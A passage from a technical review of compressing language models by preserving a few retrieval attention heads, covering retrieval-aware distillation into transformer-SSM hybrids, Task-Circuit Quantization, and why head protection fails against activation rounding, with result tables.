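Bick and colleagues found similar heads in state-space models, which are recurrent models that compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size. Their memory use doesn't grow with the text, but they easily lose exact details. The researchers trained recurrent layers to imitate the layers of Llama-3.1-8B one by one. The resulting model scored 33% on MMLU, compared with 67% for the original. Restoring a single attention head from layer 17 raised the score to 44%, and restoring a second head from the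 same layer raised it to 50%. Restoring most other layers had little effect or lowered the score.

### Retrieval-aware distillation

This result suggests replacing most attention heads with recurrent ones and keeping the few that retrieve. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) did this with Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*. Their method copies the chosen heads directly, unlike circuit distillation, which trains a student's heads to resemble the teacher's.

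To choose which heads to keep, Bick and colleagues ablated each head of the teacher separately and measured accuracy on key-value retrieval. In the Llama model, accuracy was 6.1% without the most important head, 15.0% without the tenth and 18.1% without the fortieth. The ranking is therefore much clearer at the top than further down. Ablating one head at a time can also miss important heads when other heads can take over their function.

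They kept the highest-ranked heads and all the MLPs, and replaced the other heads with recurrent units. They then trained each layer to reproduce the teacher's output and finally distilled the whole model, using 12 billion tokens in total. The table shows accuracy in percent for the Llama students. The last column compares their average on five retrieval-heavy tasks with the teacher's.

| Attention heads kept | Extracting facts from web pages | Key-value retrieval | MMLU | Math problems | Share of teacher's average |
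|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 39.2 | 25.1 | 49.2 |
| 5 | 66.0 | 90.0 | 40.3 | 30.0 | 88.3 |
| 10 | 71.1 | 99.0 | 42.1 | 34.4 | 95.0 |
| 20 | 72.5 | 99.3 | 43.0 | 34.0 | 95.8 |
| All 512 | 75.3 | 99.4 | 45.0 | 35.8 | 98.2 |
| Teacher | 78.6 | 99.3 | 46.0 | 33.1 | 100 |

Keeping ten attention heads, or 2% of the total, is enough for a student to reach 95% of its teacher's average score. The Qwen student reached 96.4% with ten of its 336 heads. On tests of knowledge and common sense, the students matched their teachers even with no attention heads.

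The average includes key-value retrieval, the task Bick and colleagues used to choose the heads. When that task is excluded, the ten-head students reach 92.7% of the teacher's average for Llama and 95.0% for Qwen, and the students with no attention heads reach about 66%. The ten heads therefore help on other tasks too, but less than the full average suggests.

Bick and colleagues trained control students that kept whole layers of attention at regular intervals. With 128 heads, these students reached 89.3% to 98.3% of the teacher's average, depending on which layers they kept, and with 96 heads they reached 82.1% to 95.5%. Choosing heads individually clearly lets a student keep fewer of them, but no student kept ten random heads, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the ranking.

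A second test checked whether the kept heads still performed retrieval after distillation. In a student with 20 attention heads, 11 of them each lowered retrieval accuracy below 70% when ablated. Only five of the 492 recurrent heads did so, but ablating one of those five reduced accuracy to 1.6%, so the student had come to depend on a new recurrent head as well as the attention heads it inherited.

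Bick and colleagues report that their model needs five to six times less memory than comparable hybrids. The estimate assumes ten attention heads and a recurrent state of size 8, but the ten-head student in the table had a state of size 64. With 20 heads, reducing the state from 64 to 8 lowered the student's average from 95.8% to 90.0% of the teacher's. Applying their memory formula to the ten-head student with a state of size 64 gives about 14.6 megabytes for 4,096 tokens. This is about 2.5 times less than a hybrid with 128 heads and nine times less than the teacher, but the student saves no memory at 128 tokens.

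### Task-Circuit Quantization

Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, protect individual weights instead of heads. They first quantize the whole model as a trial, to see how much each weight would change. They then score every weight $W$ by

$$|W| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right| \cdot |W_{\text{quant}} - W|,$$

where $L$ is the loss on examples of the task. The last two factors estimate how much rounding the weight would change the loss, in the same way that edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a connection. The first factor keeps large, influential weights from scoring near zero just because they happen to lie close to a rounding level. About 0.35% of weights, those with the highest scores, stay at 16 bits, and GPTQ rounds the rest.

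The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3-8B in percent. SliM-LLM, the strongest competing method, gives more bits to important blocks of weights. All three methods used examples of the task.

| Method | MMLU, 2 bits | Math, 2 bits | MMLU, 3 bits | Math, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 26.8 | 2.9 | 56.3 | 52.0 |
| SliM-LLM | 34.8 | 20.1 | 62.0 | 66.2 |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 49.2 | 36.1 | 63.3 | 67.1 |
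| No quantization | 66.5 | 73.5 | 66.5 | 73.5 |

The scoring rule matters most at two bits. Protecting the largest weights gave 33.0% on MMLU, while protecting those with the largest gradients gave 42.7%. The examples also matter, since the two-bit model scored 48.0% on the humanities part of MMLU with examples from the same subjects but 31.2% with examples from Wikipedia.

Xiao and colleagues call the protected weights a circuit, but they define it only as a set of weights associated with performance on a task. They don't identify a computation or test copying, so their results don't show whether the protected weights belong to induction heads.

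### Why protection fails against activation rounding

Keeping a few heads precise works well in RazorAttention and retrieval-aware distillation. But keeping 30 heads at eight bits hardly helped against activation rounding, probably because the heads' input still contained errors from earlier layers. The first two methods leave that input closer to normal.

RazorAttention leaves the activations at full precision. A head that never used distant text produces nearly the same output with a shorter cache, so the retrieval heads after it get nearly normal input. In retrieval-aware distillation, most of the heads before a retained one are new, but training has brought each layer's output close to the teacher's. In their rounding experiments, Sathyanarayanan and Xu also found that random noise as large as the rounding error damages retrieval through the same heads. This suggests that the heads are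 sensitive to errors from any source.

Task-Circuit Quantization fits this explanation because it protects weights throughout the model, including in early layers. It recovered 56% of the MMLU accuracy that GPTQ lost at two bits and 68% at three bits.

Keeping activations at eight bits in every layer up to the last retrieval head would directly test whether errors inherited from earlier layers are the problem. If they are, retrieval should recover almost completely. In Qwen3-4B, however, some of the heads that matter for copying are in layers 22–24 of 36, so most of the model would run at eight bits and much of the saving would be lost.
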